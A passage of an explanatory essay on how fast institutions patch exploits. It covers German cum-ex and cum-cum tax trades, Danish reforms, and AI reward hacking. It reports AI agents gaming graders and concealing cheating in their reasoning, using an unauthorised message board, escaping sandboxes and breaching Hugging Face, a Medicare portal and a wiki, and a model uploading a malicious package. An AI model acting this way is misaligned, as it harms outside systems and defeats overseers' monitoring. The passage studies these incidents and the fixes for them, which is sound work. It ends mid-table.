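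A cum-cum trade produces only one refund, but it lets a foreign investor avoid a tax the state would otherwise have kept. Suppose a foreign owner who can't reclaim the €125,000 lends the shares to a German bank for a few days around the dividend date. The bank receives €375,000, reclaims the €125,000 and returns the shares with a fee of, say, €475,000. The owner is €100,000 better off, the bank makes €25,000 and the state keeps none of the tax.

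### Who knew, and who could act

The German parliament's inquiry into the trades, which reported in 2017, traced the first formally recorded cum-ex case to 1990, according to Liste. Bankers told the inquiry they had known of isolated double refunds since the late 1970s (testimony summarised in Haufe's *BT*). The inquiry also found descriptions from 1992 of people deliberately "producing" tax certificates (Wagner and Wei 2020, *Cum-Ex Trading*). The regional central bank in Hesse published one of these descriptions, according to *Fazit* (Pitterle 2017), a critical account by the Left party's representative on the inquiry.

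| By | Who knew | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Deutsche Bank and the regional central bank in Hesse | warn the authorities |
| 1997 | the banking association's tax committee | propose a law to the finance ministry |
| December 2002 | the finance ministry | draft a law for parliament |
| 2007 | BaFin, the financial regulator | pass what it knew to the tax authorities |

For at least ten years, the people known to have understood the problem could not change the law themselves. The banks could have refused to take part, and some tried to prevent false certificates, but others were making money from the trades.

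A court ruling made the exploit easier to defend. On December 15, 1999, the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, decided that a buyer on the stock exchange could become the beneficial owner of shares as soon as the contract was made. Spengel (2021), a tax economist at the University of Mannheim, points out that the seller in that case actually owned the shares. But banks relied on the ruling for their tax certificates, and Lotzgeselle, a presiding judge at Hesse's tax court, considers this a main cause of the multiple refunds.

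Cum-ex trading grew from a niche practice into a business during the 2000s. Wagner and Wei cite the inquiry's count of at least 570 suspicious cases between 2009 and 2011. According to *Cum Ex und was daraus folgt* (2021), by the campaign group Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, traders or executives at well over a hundred German banks took part.

### The partial patch of 2007

In a letter of December 2002, the banking association proposed a solution that became law in 2007. The law required the German bank that carried out a short sale to withhold tax on the compensation payment. In the example above, the short seller's bank would have had to send the state €125,000, so the buyer's certificate would have certified tax that someone had paid.

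The law did not apply to foreign banks, so a short seller could avoid it by selling through a bank in London. Wagner and Wei note that cum-ex trading had become international by this time at the latest. The gap for foreign banks did not surprise the people who had worked on the proposal. A tax manager at HSBC's German bank told the inquiry that it was clear the solution would work only for domestic banks. Another witness said that Clearstream, which settles German share trades, had rejected an alternative because it could not identify foreign short sales.

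The ministry tried again with a circular in May 2009, which Pitterle also judges ineffective. In June 2011, parliament passed a law that took effect on January 1, 2012. Since then, the bank that holds the final owner's shares has had to both withhold the tax and issue the certificate, so a bank can no longer certify a tax payment that someone else was responsible for making.

The exposure window for cum-ex lasted at least 21 years, including just over nine years after the letter to the ministry. The partial patch came about four years after the letter, and the patch that worked came about five years later.

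### From cum-ex to cum-cum

Buettner and colleagues tested the 2012 patch by looking at trading in large German companies' shares just before the dividend date. They compared taxable dividends with tax-free ones, which offered no refund. From 2009 to 2011, trading jumped in the last two days before the date, and the jump was largely confined to taxable dividends. It faded after the patch.

Share lending did not fall, though. The *Supplemental Appendix The Big Short (Interest)*, by Casi, Gavrilova and colleagues, suggests that this was because cum-cum trades rose as cum-ex trades ended. Traders who could no longer do cum-ex had a reason to switch to cum-cum, but some of the increase might have happened anyway, because dividends were recovering from the financial crisis and this made cum-cum more profitable.

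In August 2015, the Federal Fiscal Court ruled for the first time that a borrower of shares in a cum-cum trade had not become their owner and could not claim the refund. The government published a draft law that December, and parliament passed it in 2016. To get the refund, an investor now had to own the shares for at least 45 days around the dividend date while bearing at least 70 per cent of the risk of a price change. The law applied retroactively from January 1, 2016, so it covered that spring, when most companies pay their dividends. Until the reform, Germany had the highest share lending around dividend dates of 15 European countries. Afterward, the jump in lending around those dates disappeared.

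Some cum-cum trades may have continued in another form. Spengel told the investigative newsroom Correctiv that the law had only made them more difficult, while the ministry said it had no evidence of specific cases. Lending data wouldn't show a trade in which an investor sells the shares and buys them back, so the lack of a jump in that data doesn't prove that cum-cum trades stopped.

The courts also became stricter about past trades. In March 2020, a criminal court in Bonn convicted two British traders of tax evasion, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the judgment in July 2021. The Bonn court also ordered the Hamburg bank M.M. Warburg to give up €176 million in cum-ex profits. The legality of a cum-cum trade depends on whether ownership really passed and whether the arrangement was abusive (Spengel, 2025). DW reports 253 suspected cases under investigation in Germany, involving €7.3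 billion. Some older claims have expired, so the state can no longer recover that money.

### Why the loss estimates differ

| Trades in Germany | Period | Estimated loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cum-ex | 2002–2018 | about €1.6 billion | unusual trading before dividends |
| Cum-ex | 2005–2011 | at least €7.2 billion | settlement records |
| Cum-ex | 1999–2011 | about €12 billion | a whistleblower's email |
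| Cum-cum | 2001–2016 | €49 billion to €82 billion | foreign share ownership |

Wagner and Wei give the lowest estimate. They compared trading in the three days before each dividend with a baseline of 100 earlier trading days, then multiplied the extra shares traded by the dividend and the tax rate. The result is less than a quarter of the €7.2 billion estimate, though they describe it as close. Their trading data probably missed many private deals between banks. Buettner and colleagues found that these deals rose much more before dividends than trades on the exchange did.

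Spengel, Dutt and Vay's *Schätzung des durch Cum/Ex-Geschäfte mit Leerverkäufen entstandenen Steuerschadens* (2017) uses Clearstream records that the inquiry had requested and treats €7.2 billion as the minimum tax loss. The finance ministry's figure is €5.3 billion, according to Financier Worldwide's *Cum-ex*. The parliament's research service notes in *Einzelfrage zu Steuerausfällen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2019) that the inquiry could neither confirm nor refute the whistleblower's €12 billion, and that inquiry members also mentioned €10 billion and €32 billion.

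The cum-cum figure is much higher partly because it covers more years and a different trade. Spengel and Peitzmeier (2017), in *Schätzung des durch Cum/Cum-Geschäfte entstandenen Steuerschadens*, also assumed that every foreign shareholder who couldn't credit the German tax used cum-cum trades to avoid it, so their estimate is closer to an upper limit than a measurement.

Cum-cum was probably still the larger of the two trades. Before 2012, share lending in Germany rose around dividend dates by about 9 per cent of the shares available for public trading, while turnover rose by 1.1 per cent. Casi and colleagues argue that even if all the extra turnover came from cum-ex, cum-ex could account for at most about 12 per cent of the tax-driven trades. The often quoted figure of €150 billion covers both kinds of trade in 12 countries over two decades, so it is not an estimate of Germany's loss.

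### What happened when Denmark acted

Denmark stopped all dividend tax refunds on August 6, 2015, which also held up legitimate claims. New rules took effect on March 17, 2016. Claimants had to document that they were the beneficial owners of the shares. In a short-term loan only the lender counted as the owner, so a bank that borrowed shares for a few days could no longer claim the refund.

Casi, Gavrilova and colleagues studied the effect in *The Big Short (Interest)* (2022), using daily records of share lending from 2010 to 2019. On ordinary days, 1.3 per cent of the Danish shares available for public trading were on loan. Before the reform, that proportion rose by about 4 percentage points around dividend dates. (The abstract of the first draft, *Dividend Withholding Tax Arbitrage Across Europe* (2021), gives 4 to 6.) After the reform, the increase disappeared in Denmark but continued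 in Sweden, Norway and Finland.

The study makes three comparisons at once: dividend dates with ordinary days, the years before the reform with those after it, and Denmark with its neighbours. Suppose the jump in share lending on dividend dates fell from 4 per cent to zero in Denmark and from 5 to 4 per cent in the neighbouring countries (the neighbours' figures are invented). One percentage point of Denmark's fall could be part of a regional trend, and the reform would account for the other three. A general decline in share lending can't explain the result, because it would have affected ordinary days too.

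The jump might also have had non-tax causes, such as investors borrowing shares to get new ones at a discount. But the Danish rules left those trades as profitable as before, so they should have continued.

Tax records support the same conclusion. Refunds fell from 58 per cent of the dividend tax that Denmark collected in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2017. The reform raised Denmark's annual revenue from the tax by about $1.3 billion, or 130 per cent, relative to a weighted average of the other three countries. This estimate rests on only three comparison countries, but it would also reflect any trades that had moved out of the lending market. The researchers found no lasting harm to share prices, company investment or dividends.

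Suspending refunds protected the treasury, but it took a permanent rule change to end the trades. Lending fell most after the new rules were in place. During the suspension, many traders apparently kept going in case Denmark started paying again on the old terms.

The exploit persisted in neighbouring countries that did not change their rules. The jump in those countries shrank somewhat, so there is no sign that Danish trades moved there. It may have shrunk because German court cases had frightened some investors. Wagner and Wei's data, which end in 2018, suggest that cum-ex may also have continued in France, Switzerland and Poland.

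### Why Germany took so long

The trades were hard to follow, and Pitterle argues that the ministry lacked the expertise to understand the 2002 letter. Clearstream's difficulty with foreign short sales also suggests that complexity contributed to the delay. However, the letter included a solution, and the ministry still took four years to get it into law. A former head of Deutsche Bank's German tax department guessed that it was a low priority for the ministry. Several bankers testified that nobody in the mid-2000s could have foreseen how large the trades would become, which would explain the low priority but would also excuse the banks.

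Denmark's speed suggests that complexity alone doesn't require years of delay. The comparison is a little unfair to Germany, because by 2015 Denmark could learn from the German case and needed only an administrative change.

The evidence that lobbying shaped the 2007 law is stronger than the evidence that lobbying delayed it. A lawyer who had helped organise cum-ex trades, later a key prosecution witness, testified in Bonn that he and his partner had contributed to the banking association's draft. He claimed that the final law did not change "a single comma" of it. If so, people who profited from the exploit helped write the law meant to stop it. But the association had raised the problem itself, and its representatives denied stalling. Liste suggests that the banks wanted legal certainty because they could be liable for false certificates. This is consistent with the final law, which protected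 German banks and left the foreign route open.

Responsibility was also divided. Pitterle writes that BaFin knew from a 2007 audit that German banks were doing cum-ex trades, but considered tax outside its remit. It also did not consider the trades unlawful, although the ministry did. Germany's states handle most tax enforcement. Stanford CASI's *Germany's CumEx and CumCum financial scandals reveal how democratic institutions fail* describes how Hamburg at first declined to reclaim tens of millions of euros from Warburg, shortly after the bank's co-owner met the mayor. The case shows how much could depend on one local decision, though the timing doesn't prove political influence. Divided responsibility explains the slow enforcement better than the slow legislation, since the ministry could have drafted a broader law without BaFin or the states.

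Officials may also have feared admitting how much money the state had lost, though the evidence for this is only indirect. Pitterle complained in 2017 that two finance ministers, Peer Steinbrück and Wolfgang Schäuble, still saw no failings in their ministry, but they may have sincerely believed there were none. In 2019 the government told parliament that it had no basis for estimating the tax lost through cum-cum trades. Without an estimate, officials had no figure to admit and less reason to treat the problem as urgent.

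## AI systems that exploit their own training and tests

An AI company writes the tests its models train on, scores the answers, and owns the models that exploit the scoring. It can change any of these without needing a parliament's approval or waiting for customers to install an update. Yet in 2026, agents at OpenAI exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel for about ten weeks, with one short break. Anthropic took about seven months to notice that one of its models had broken into outside systems.

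### How a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score in training or testing without doing what its designers meant the score to measure. It often arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and a program called a grader scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose an AI model is asked to write a program that counts the working days between two dates, and the grader checks it on five pairs of dates. A proper solution has to handle weekends, leap years and public holidays. If the model can read the tests, it can instead write a program that recognises those five pairs and prints the expected answers. This program gets full marks but is useless for any other dates.

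Suppose also that the model does this in 5 of its first 100 attempts, and that one in five of its honest attempts succeeds. That makes 19 honest successes and 5 fake ones, so 21 per cent are fake. If the next version of the model simply imitated the successes, and honest attempts still worked one time in five, fakes would make up 57 per cent of successes in the second round and 87 per cent in the third. Real training changes a model in smaller steps, and honest attempts usually improve too. But if a task is impossible, the model can only learn to cheat on it, because only fake solutions score.

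OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes a real case in which an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a browser) had to recreate software that it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, which it copied. The grader gave the agent a high score, so training reinforced the behaviour.

### Repairing the test or the model

Repairing the grader is usually the quickest patch. In the dates example, a programmer could hide the tests or use new dates each time. But this fixes only one flaw, and the next task may have a different one. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some still get through as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable.

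Changing the task can remove the reason to cheat. ExploitGym, a test of whether models can write working exploits for software flaws, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI has never received a correct answer from any model for 198 of them. When OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages about the test, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Dropping the unsolved tasks would probably have prevented much of the trouble, but it would also have made the test less useful for measuring stronger models, which might solve some of them.

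A company can also use a second program or model to detect cheating and deduct points for it, but this works only on cheating that the checker recognises. The slowest option is to retrain the model on tasks or examples that discourage cheating in general. Retraining can be a structural fix because it targets the tendency to cheat rather than a single exploit, but the company then has to test the new version for new faults.

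All these patches require distinguishing cheating from ingenuity, which OpenAI finds hard. Most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project, which a user might welcome in ordinary work.

### How often models cheat

The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 0.7 per cent on a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

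Rates of this behaviour have often fallen from one model to the next. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 wrote answers tailored to the tests 67 per cent less often, on average, than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The table shows later results from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, for tasks that have no honest solution.

| Impossible tasks | Model | Cheating without a warning | Cheating when told not to |
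|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every comparison and responded better to the warning. A warning is an attractive patch because it takes effect at once, but the older model cheated more often on the computer tasks with the warning than without it. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, so each may be based on as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the two models' results in the first column would differ by only three attempts.

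Cheating can also increase while a single model is being trained. OpenAI reread the reasoning of the model mainly responsible for its July incident and found that both cheating and attempts to access parts of the computer system not involved in the task had increased over the training runs.

Some evidence suggests that a model that learns to cheat also misbehaves in other ways, which would make a long exposure window during training more dangerous. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used openly available models to repeat an earlier experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The models consistently learned to cheat, and this led to serious misbehaviour in some of the other tests, but not consistently.

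### When a penalty falls on the reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering. This text is called a chain of thought. When a model is about to cheat, it often writes that it will do so, which helps people find reward hacks. Developers may then be tempted to penalise the model for what it writes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for cheating to the model's written reasoning as well. During the run, language about cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the finished solutions associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

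In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, language about cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from only two runs.

Someone tracking only the wording would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half. If there were 100 hacks at the start and their number grew in line with the features of the solutions, to 126, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the model discussed cheating much less but still mentioned most of its hacks.

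Suppose, for illustration, that a successful solution earns 1 point and the checker deducts 0.9 for any cheating it notices. If one in five honest attempts succeeds, honest work earns 0.2 points on average. Cheating openly earns 0.1, while cheating silently earns 1 if the checker misses it, so training favours silent cheating. To make honest work the better choice, the checker would have to catch about nine in ten silent hacks from the solutions alone. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so cheating would still score slightly higher even if the checker caught every hack.

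The British tax authority had a similar problem when it began to demand disputed tax up front from users of disclosed schemes, which gave promoters a reason to stop disclosing them. OpenAI researchers had also found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a model penalised for thinking about cheating could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the accident as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

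Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not yet exist. OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer model Astra revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026).

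### The incidents of 2026

Several AI systems went beyond cheating on tests and interfered with real computer systems. The table combines dates from OpenAI and Anthropic with press reports. Engadget covered the wiki, and Information Age covered the Medicare portal, which gives access to Australian health insurance data. The count of 19 cases comes from Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and some of these cases may also appear in other rows.

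| Incident | First occurrence | Noticed by the company | Stopped | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet through an internal server | May 12 | about May 26 | July 5–6, then again July 20 | July and August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19–20 | July 13 | Hugging Face told July 20, public July 21 |
| OpenAI agents edit a German wiki | mid-May | unknown | unknown | September |
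| OpenAI agent breaches Australian Medicare portal | June | unknown | unknown | government told in September |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | mostly May and June | unknown | unknown | by October 16 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | unknown | September |
| Three other Claude models break into outside systems | April at the earliest | July 23–24 | tests halted July 23 | victims notified July 27, public July 30 |
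| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission in a UK government test | unknown | unknown | unknown | August 4 |

The list is certainly incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also found one of its models had broken into real systems during testing. In September, Fortune (2026) linked OpenAI's agents to more websites, including a Vanderbilt University page they requested tens of thousands of times.

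### A patch that lasted two days

OpenAI's record of the Hugging Face incident is detailed enough to time each step. The company ran its agents in sealed environments but let them fetch software from a shared internal server. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

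An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline only after the agents' heavy use crashed it on July 4. The company then closed the openings it had found and brought a rebuilt server into service early on July 6.

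Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server on July 8, less than 47 hours later. The hacking tests had resumed only on July 7, so the agents in them needed a day at most. They also set up a new message board on July 8, using a part of the server that the repair had not covered.

The July 6 repair was a point fix. It closed the openings in the server, but it also left the model with a habit of using unofficial channels. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the first message board was working, and training had rewarded that habit. A software company doesn't face this problem, because nobody expects a patch to change what attackers have already learned.

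*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used the new message board to help each other cheat. They had a method that worked on any ExploitGym task within four hours. But they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly expected OpenAI's grader to reject answers plainly obtained by cheating, so many began working on ways to make the cheating look legitimate.

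About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their most common reason was to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it. Others were looking for answers to specific tasks. So the mere expectation of an anti-cheating check had helped push the agents from a simple exploit towards more harmful ones.

Hugging Face detected and ended the attack without knowing who was responsible, then announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, after agents had also broken into its internal systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day it connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face, nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives a slightly longer delay, citing The Wall Street Journal.

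Detecting the message boards took about two weeks, and a lasting fix took another eight weeks, so most of the exposure window came after someone at OpenAI had seen the problem. The company says the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the first message board by early July.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, and METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's late-July monitoring.

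### What the companies and their critics blame

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew other agents in. It also says the tests ran without the safeguards on its public products. In early experiments, the instructions and software around those products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

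The other incidents suggest that the behaviour is not rare. Most of OpenAI's 19 published cases date from May or June. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki since mid-May. OpenAI also found that its training rewarded such behaviour, which suggests a more general cause than an unlucky combination of events.

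The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* focuses on the missed warnings of May and June. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The outside investigators could not determine how much OpenAI's procedures were to blame, because their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour. They also could not examine the earlier training, because nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13. METR (2026) did receive fuller records after pointing out that the first ones were incomplete.

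Critics also object that the companies decide what to disclose. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that American transparency laws did not cover these events and that voluntary disclosure had limits. The European Union requires developers to report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never on sale. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers look for the causes of the worst ones.

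Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents, which all happened in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

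By September, Anthropic thought that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, from which 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic conceded that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from their statements.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* notes that both companies largely blamed small operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard. The operational explanation is partly convincing, because the attacks would not have happened if the tests had been offline. Such a mistake takes hours to correct once someone finds it, but correcting it does not change a model that would behave the same way the next time it got out.

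### An exploiter that its owner can copy

An AI company can make a model repeat a decision with one fact changed, which a tax authority cannot do with a promoter. Anthropic edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and restarted the model from points in the middle of its attack. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

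Anthropic also showed the same evidence, one item at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The comparison suggests that commitment to the task distorted the model's judgement, which the original record alone couldn't have shown. Attempts to read the model's internal state weakly supported this interpretation.

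An AI company can search its records on a larger scale than a bank or tax office can. Anthropic started its first review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The review missed a fourth because it overlooked some of the runs with internet access. In a later search, an initial scan of about 481 million records flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then read. The search found no other cases as serious. The incidents from January and April had gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had looked for them.

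Withdrawing a model can be quick too. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down the whole family of models behind the Hugging Face attack, three days after linking the attack to them. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version. Having copies of a model makes it easier to study, but it also makes it harder to be sure that every copy is gone. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

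Retraining takes longer than a shutdown, but a company can do another round within weeks. It may also help before anyone knows exactly what went wrong. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and the behaviour had not become more common during the training runs it checked. Adding training tasks designed to improve the model's conduct still reduced the biased reasoning in a separate test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other changes the company made in the month after its first disclosure.

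Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement for a patch that did not target one particular weakness, but at that rate the exploit remains open.

A more basic problem is that the models may recognise the test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If they would refuse to do the same on the real internet, 30 per cent is too high. If they would mistake real surroundings for a simulation, as Mythos 5 appeared to do, the figure could be about right. The figure would be too low if a model behaved well only when it suspected a test. Anthropic can't settle this by repeating the exercise, since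 every repetition is also a simulation, and it can't responsibly let the models attack real companies.

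## What sets the speed of a patch

The table compares the eight cases. Some of its figures are medians, some are averages and many come from a single well-documented episode, so only large differences between cases are meaningful.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to issue a patch | Deployment lag | Workaround time | Who can impose the fix | What became of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
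| Software flaws | median 14 days for a break-in; years for some secret flaws | average 52 days from a private report | median 43 days for flaws under attack | ten days at most (one case) | the vendor, then every owner | each flaw ends, attackers move to others |
| Software flaws found by AI | usually before any attack | two weeks to over five months | not measured | not measured | maintainers, product makers and owners | most reports still open |
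| Spam and phishing | about 9 hours | about 7 more hours for full browser warnings | included in the 7 hours | minutes to hours for a web address; days or weeks for a merchant account | a mail provider or browser maker; card networks and banks | moves and returns |
| Payment fraud | weeks; years for some scams | days for a scoring model; five to eight years for a legal rule | none for a model; 10 to 20 years for chip cards | not measured | one bank for a model; regulators, banks and shops for the rest | copied cards nearly ended in Britain, other fraud grew |
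| Search rankings | up to months | hours for one site; 14 months to five years for an update | about two weeks for an update | weeks to about four years | Google, within competition law | returned |
| British tax schemes | days if disclosed; 18 months or more if not | eight days to several years | none | not measured, often short | ministers and Parliament, or the courts | returned in variants |
| Dividend tax refunds | about 12 years in Germany; not measured in Denmark | over eight years in Germany; seven months in Denmark | six months in Germany; not measured in Denmark | none needed after the 2007 law, which left a gap | parliament in Germany; the government in Denmark | double refunds ended, trades moved, then mostly stopped |
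| AI systems | two weeks to seven months | hours to six weeks | close to none | under two days | the company | returned, though newer models cheat less |

Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the break-ins Mandiant recorded in 2025. The median was 11 days in 2024 and 146 in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. Not all of these intruders got in through a software flaw.

Patch speeds vary more within most rows of the table than between rows. Google demoted one department store in about two hours but took five years to produce a general answer to paid links. Banks retrain a scoring model in days but took decades to replace the magnetic stripe. The fast patches are mostly narrow fixes, which exploiters quickly get around. Structural fixes last longer, but they are slower to make because they change the rules for everyone, so more people have to agree to them.

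### Seeing the exploit

An institution can't begin a patch before it knows about the exploit. British ministers could block a tax scheme in eight days only because the promoter had to disclose it. But an institution that knows about an exploit can still be slow to patch it. The German finance ministry knew of the double refunds for nine years before a law stopped them.

People can also respond to inspections by hiding violations. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, ran a randomised trial with Chile's fisheries agency, which bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September. Inspectors visited some street markets and penalised vendors who sold it, and researchers sent undercover shoppers to try to buy it. Many vendors took hake off display but still sold it on request, or kept it on ice and claimed it had been caught legally in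 August.

Inspections on a predictable schedule did little. More frequent visits backfired, because vendors learned the routine sooner and got better at evading them. Less frequent visits at unpredictable times greatly reduced hake sales, even counting the fish that vendors hid. An agency that relied on its inspectors' reports would have overestimated its success. A campaign that discouraged shoppers from buying hake had about two-thirds the effect of the unpredictable visits and was simpler to run.

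### Acting alone

Denmark stopped its refunds by administrative decision, whereas chip cards could not spread until banks and shops bought equipment. These cases suggest that a single body with full control can patch faster, but someone still has to treat the problem as urgent. Google controlled its own rankings and still took five years to deal with paid links, and OpenAI owned the server that its agents misused for weeks.

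A body that acts alone may also lack the authority to make its patch last. The economist Edward Kane described an American example in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition* (1984). A company that owned a bank came under Federal Reserve supervision, but the law counted a business as a bank only if it both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. A securities firm could therefore buy a bank, drop one of these activities and avoid that supervision.

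In 1983 the Fed's chairman repeatedly asked Congress for a temporary ban. Other regulators disagreed, and Congress did not pass one. That December the Fed broadened its definitions of "commercial loans" and "demand deposits" to cover most of these banks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the Fed had exceeded its powers, and Congress closed the loophole in 1987. Google's penalties for rented sections failed in Europe for a similar reason.

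Kane's *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* argues that several competing regulators adapt sooner than a single one, because firms can leave a regulator whose rules no longer suit the market. This is a good argument about outdated rules, but it is weaker for exploits, because a regulator competing for firms has a reason to tolerate exploits that benefit them.

### Harm to legitimate users

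Patches tend to take longer when they could harm honest users. Google held back automatic enforcement against rented sections out of caution, and companies test software updates before installing them. The eight-day tax fix carried little of this risk because few people have an honest use for an artificial loss. Denmark's suspension is the exception, since it came quickly despite harming honest claimants. It probably helped that the suspension was temporary and that many of the claimants were foreign investors without a vote.

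A patch can do more harm the longer an institution waits. Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, describes a company that split large deposits among many banks to keep each part under the limit for government deposit insurance. One depositor could insure up to $50 million this way, and more than 3,000 financial institutions had joined. Kane concluded that wide use gives an exploit something like a squatter's right, because authorities are reluctant to take away what so many people rely on. The British loan charge met the same difficulty when it applied to loans that contractors had taken years earlier.

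### Who profits and who pays

People who profit from an exploit can delay a patch if they have a say in it. German banks helped draft the 2007 law that left the foreign route open. Someone other than the exploiter can also block a patch. Kane reports that American bank regulators might have liked to curb money market funds, which drew savers away from banks by avoiding a cap on interest rates. According to Kane, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised the funds, fought the bank regulators' attempts to get the legal power to do so.

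An institution that profits from an exploit may still act quickly if leaving it open also costs it money. Banks that handled payments for spammers earned fees from them, but because card networks threatened fines, most accounts named in complaints soon went out of use. Britain's reimbursement rule gave banks a similar reason to act against scams.

Bearing the loss is not enough to make a government act quickly. The German and Danish treasuries were both paying out the money, but Germany acted more slowly. Kane (1991), in *Regulatory Competition and the “Generic” Financial-Services Firm*, suggests that this happens because officials' careers depend on their reputation over the next few years, while taxpayers bear losses they may never see. He warned that "what is not adequately measured will not be adequately managed." Germany's lack of an official estimate for cum-cum losses fits this warning.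 Kane praised the Australian state of Victoria for openly charging its taxpayers for part of a building society's collapse through a higher petrol tax.

None of the five factors predicts speed by itself. Most plausibly, an institution acts quickly when it can see the exploit, has secure authority to stop it and would suffer visibly from waiting. Eight cases are too few to say how much each condition contributes.

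### Three outcomes

An institution may eliminate an exploit, hold it at a level it can tolerate, or fall further behind as known problems accumulate.

| Case | Outcome so far | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
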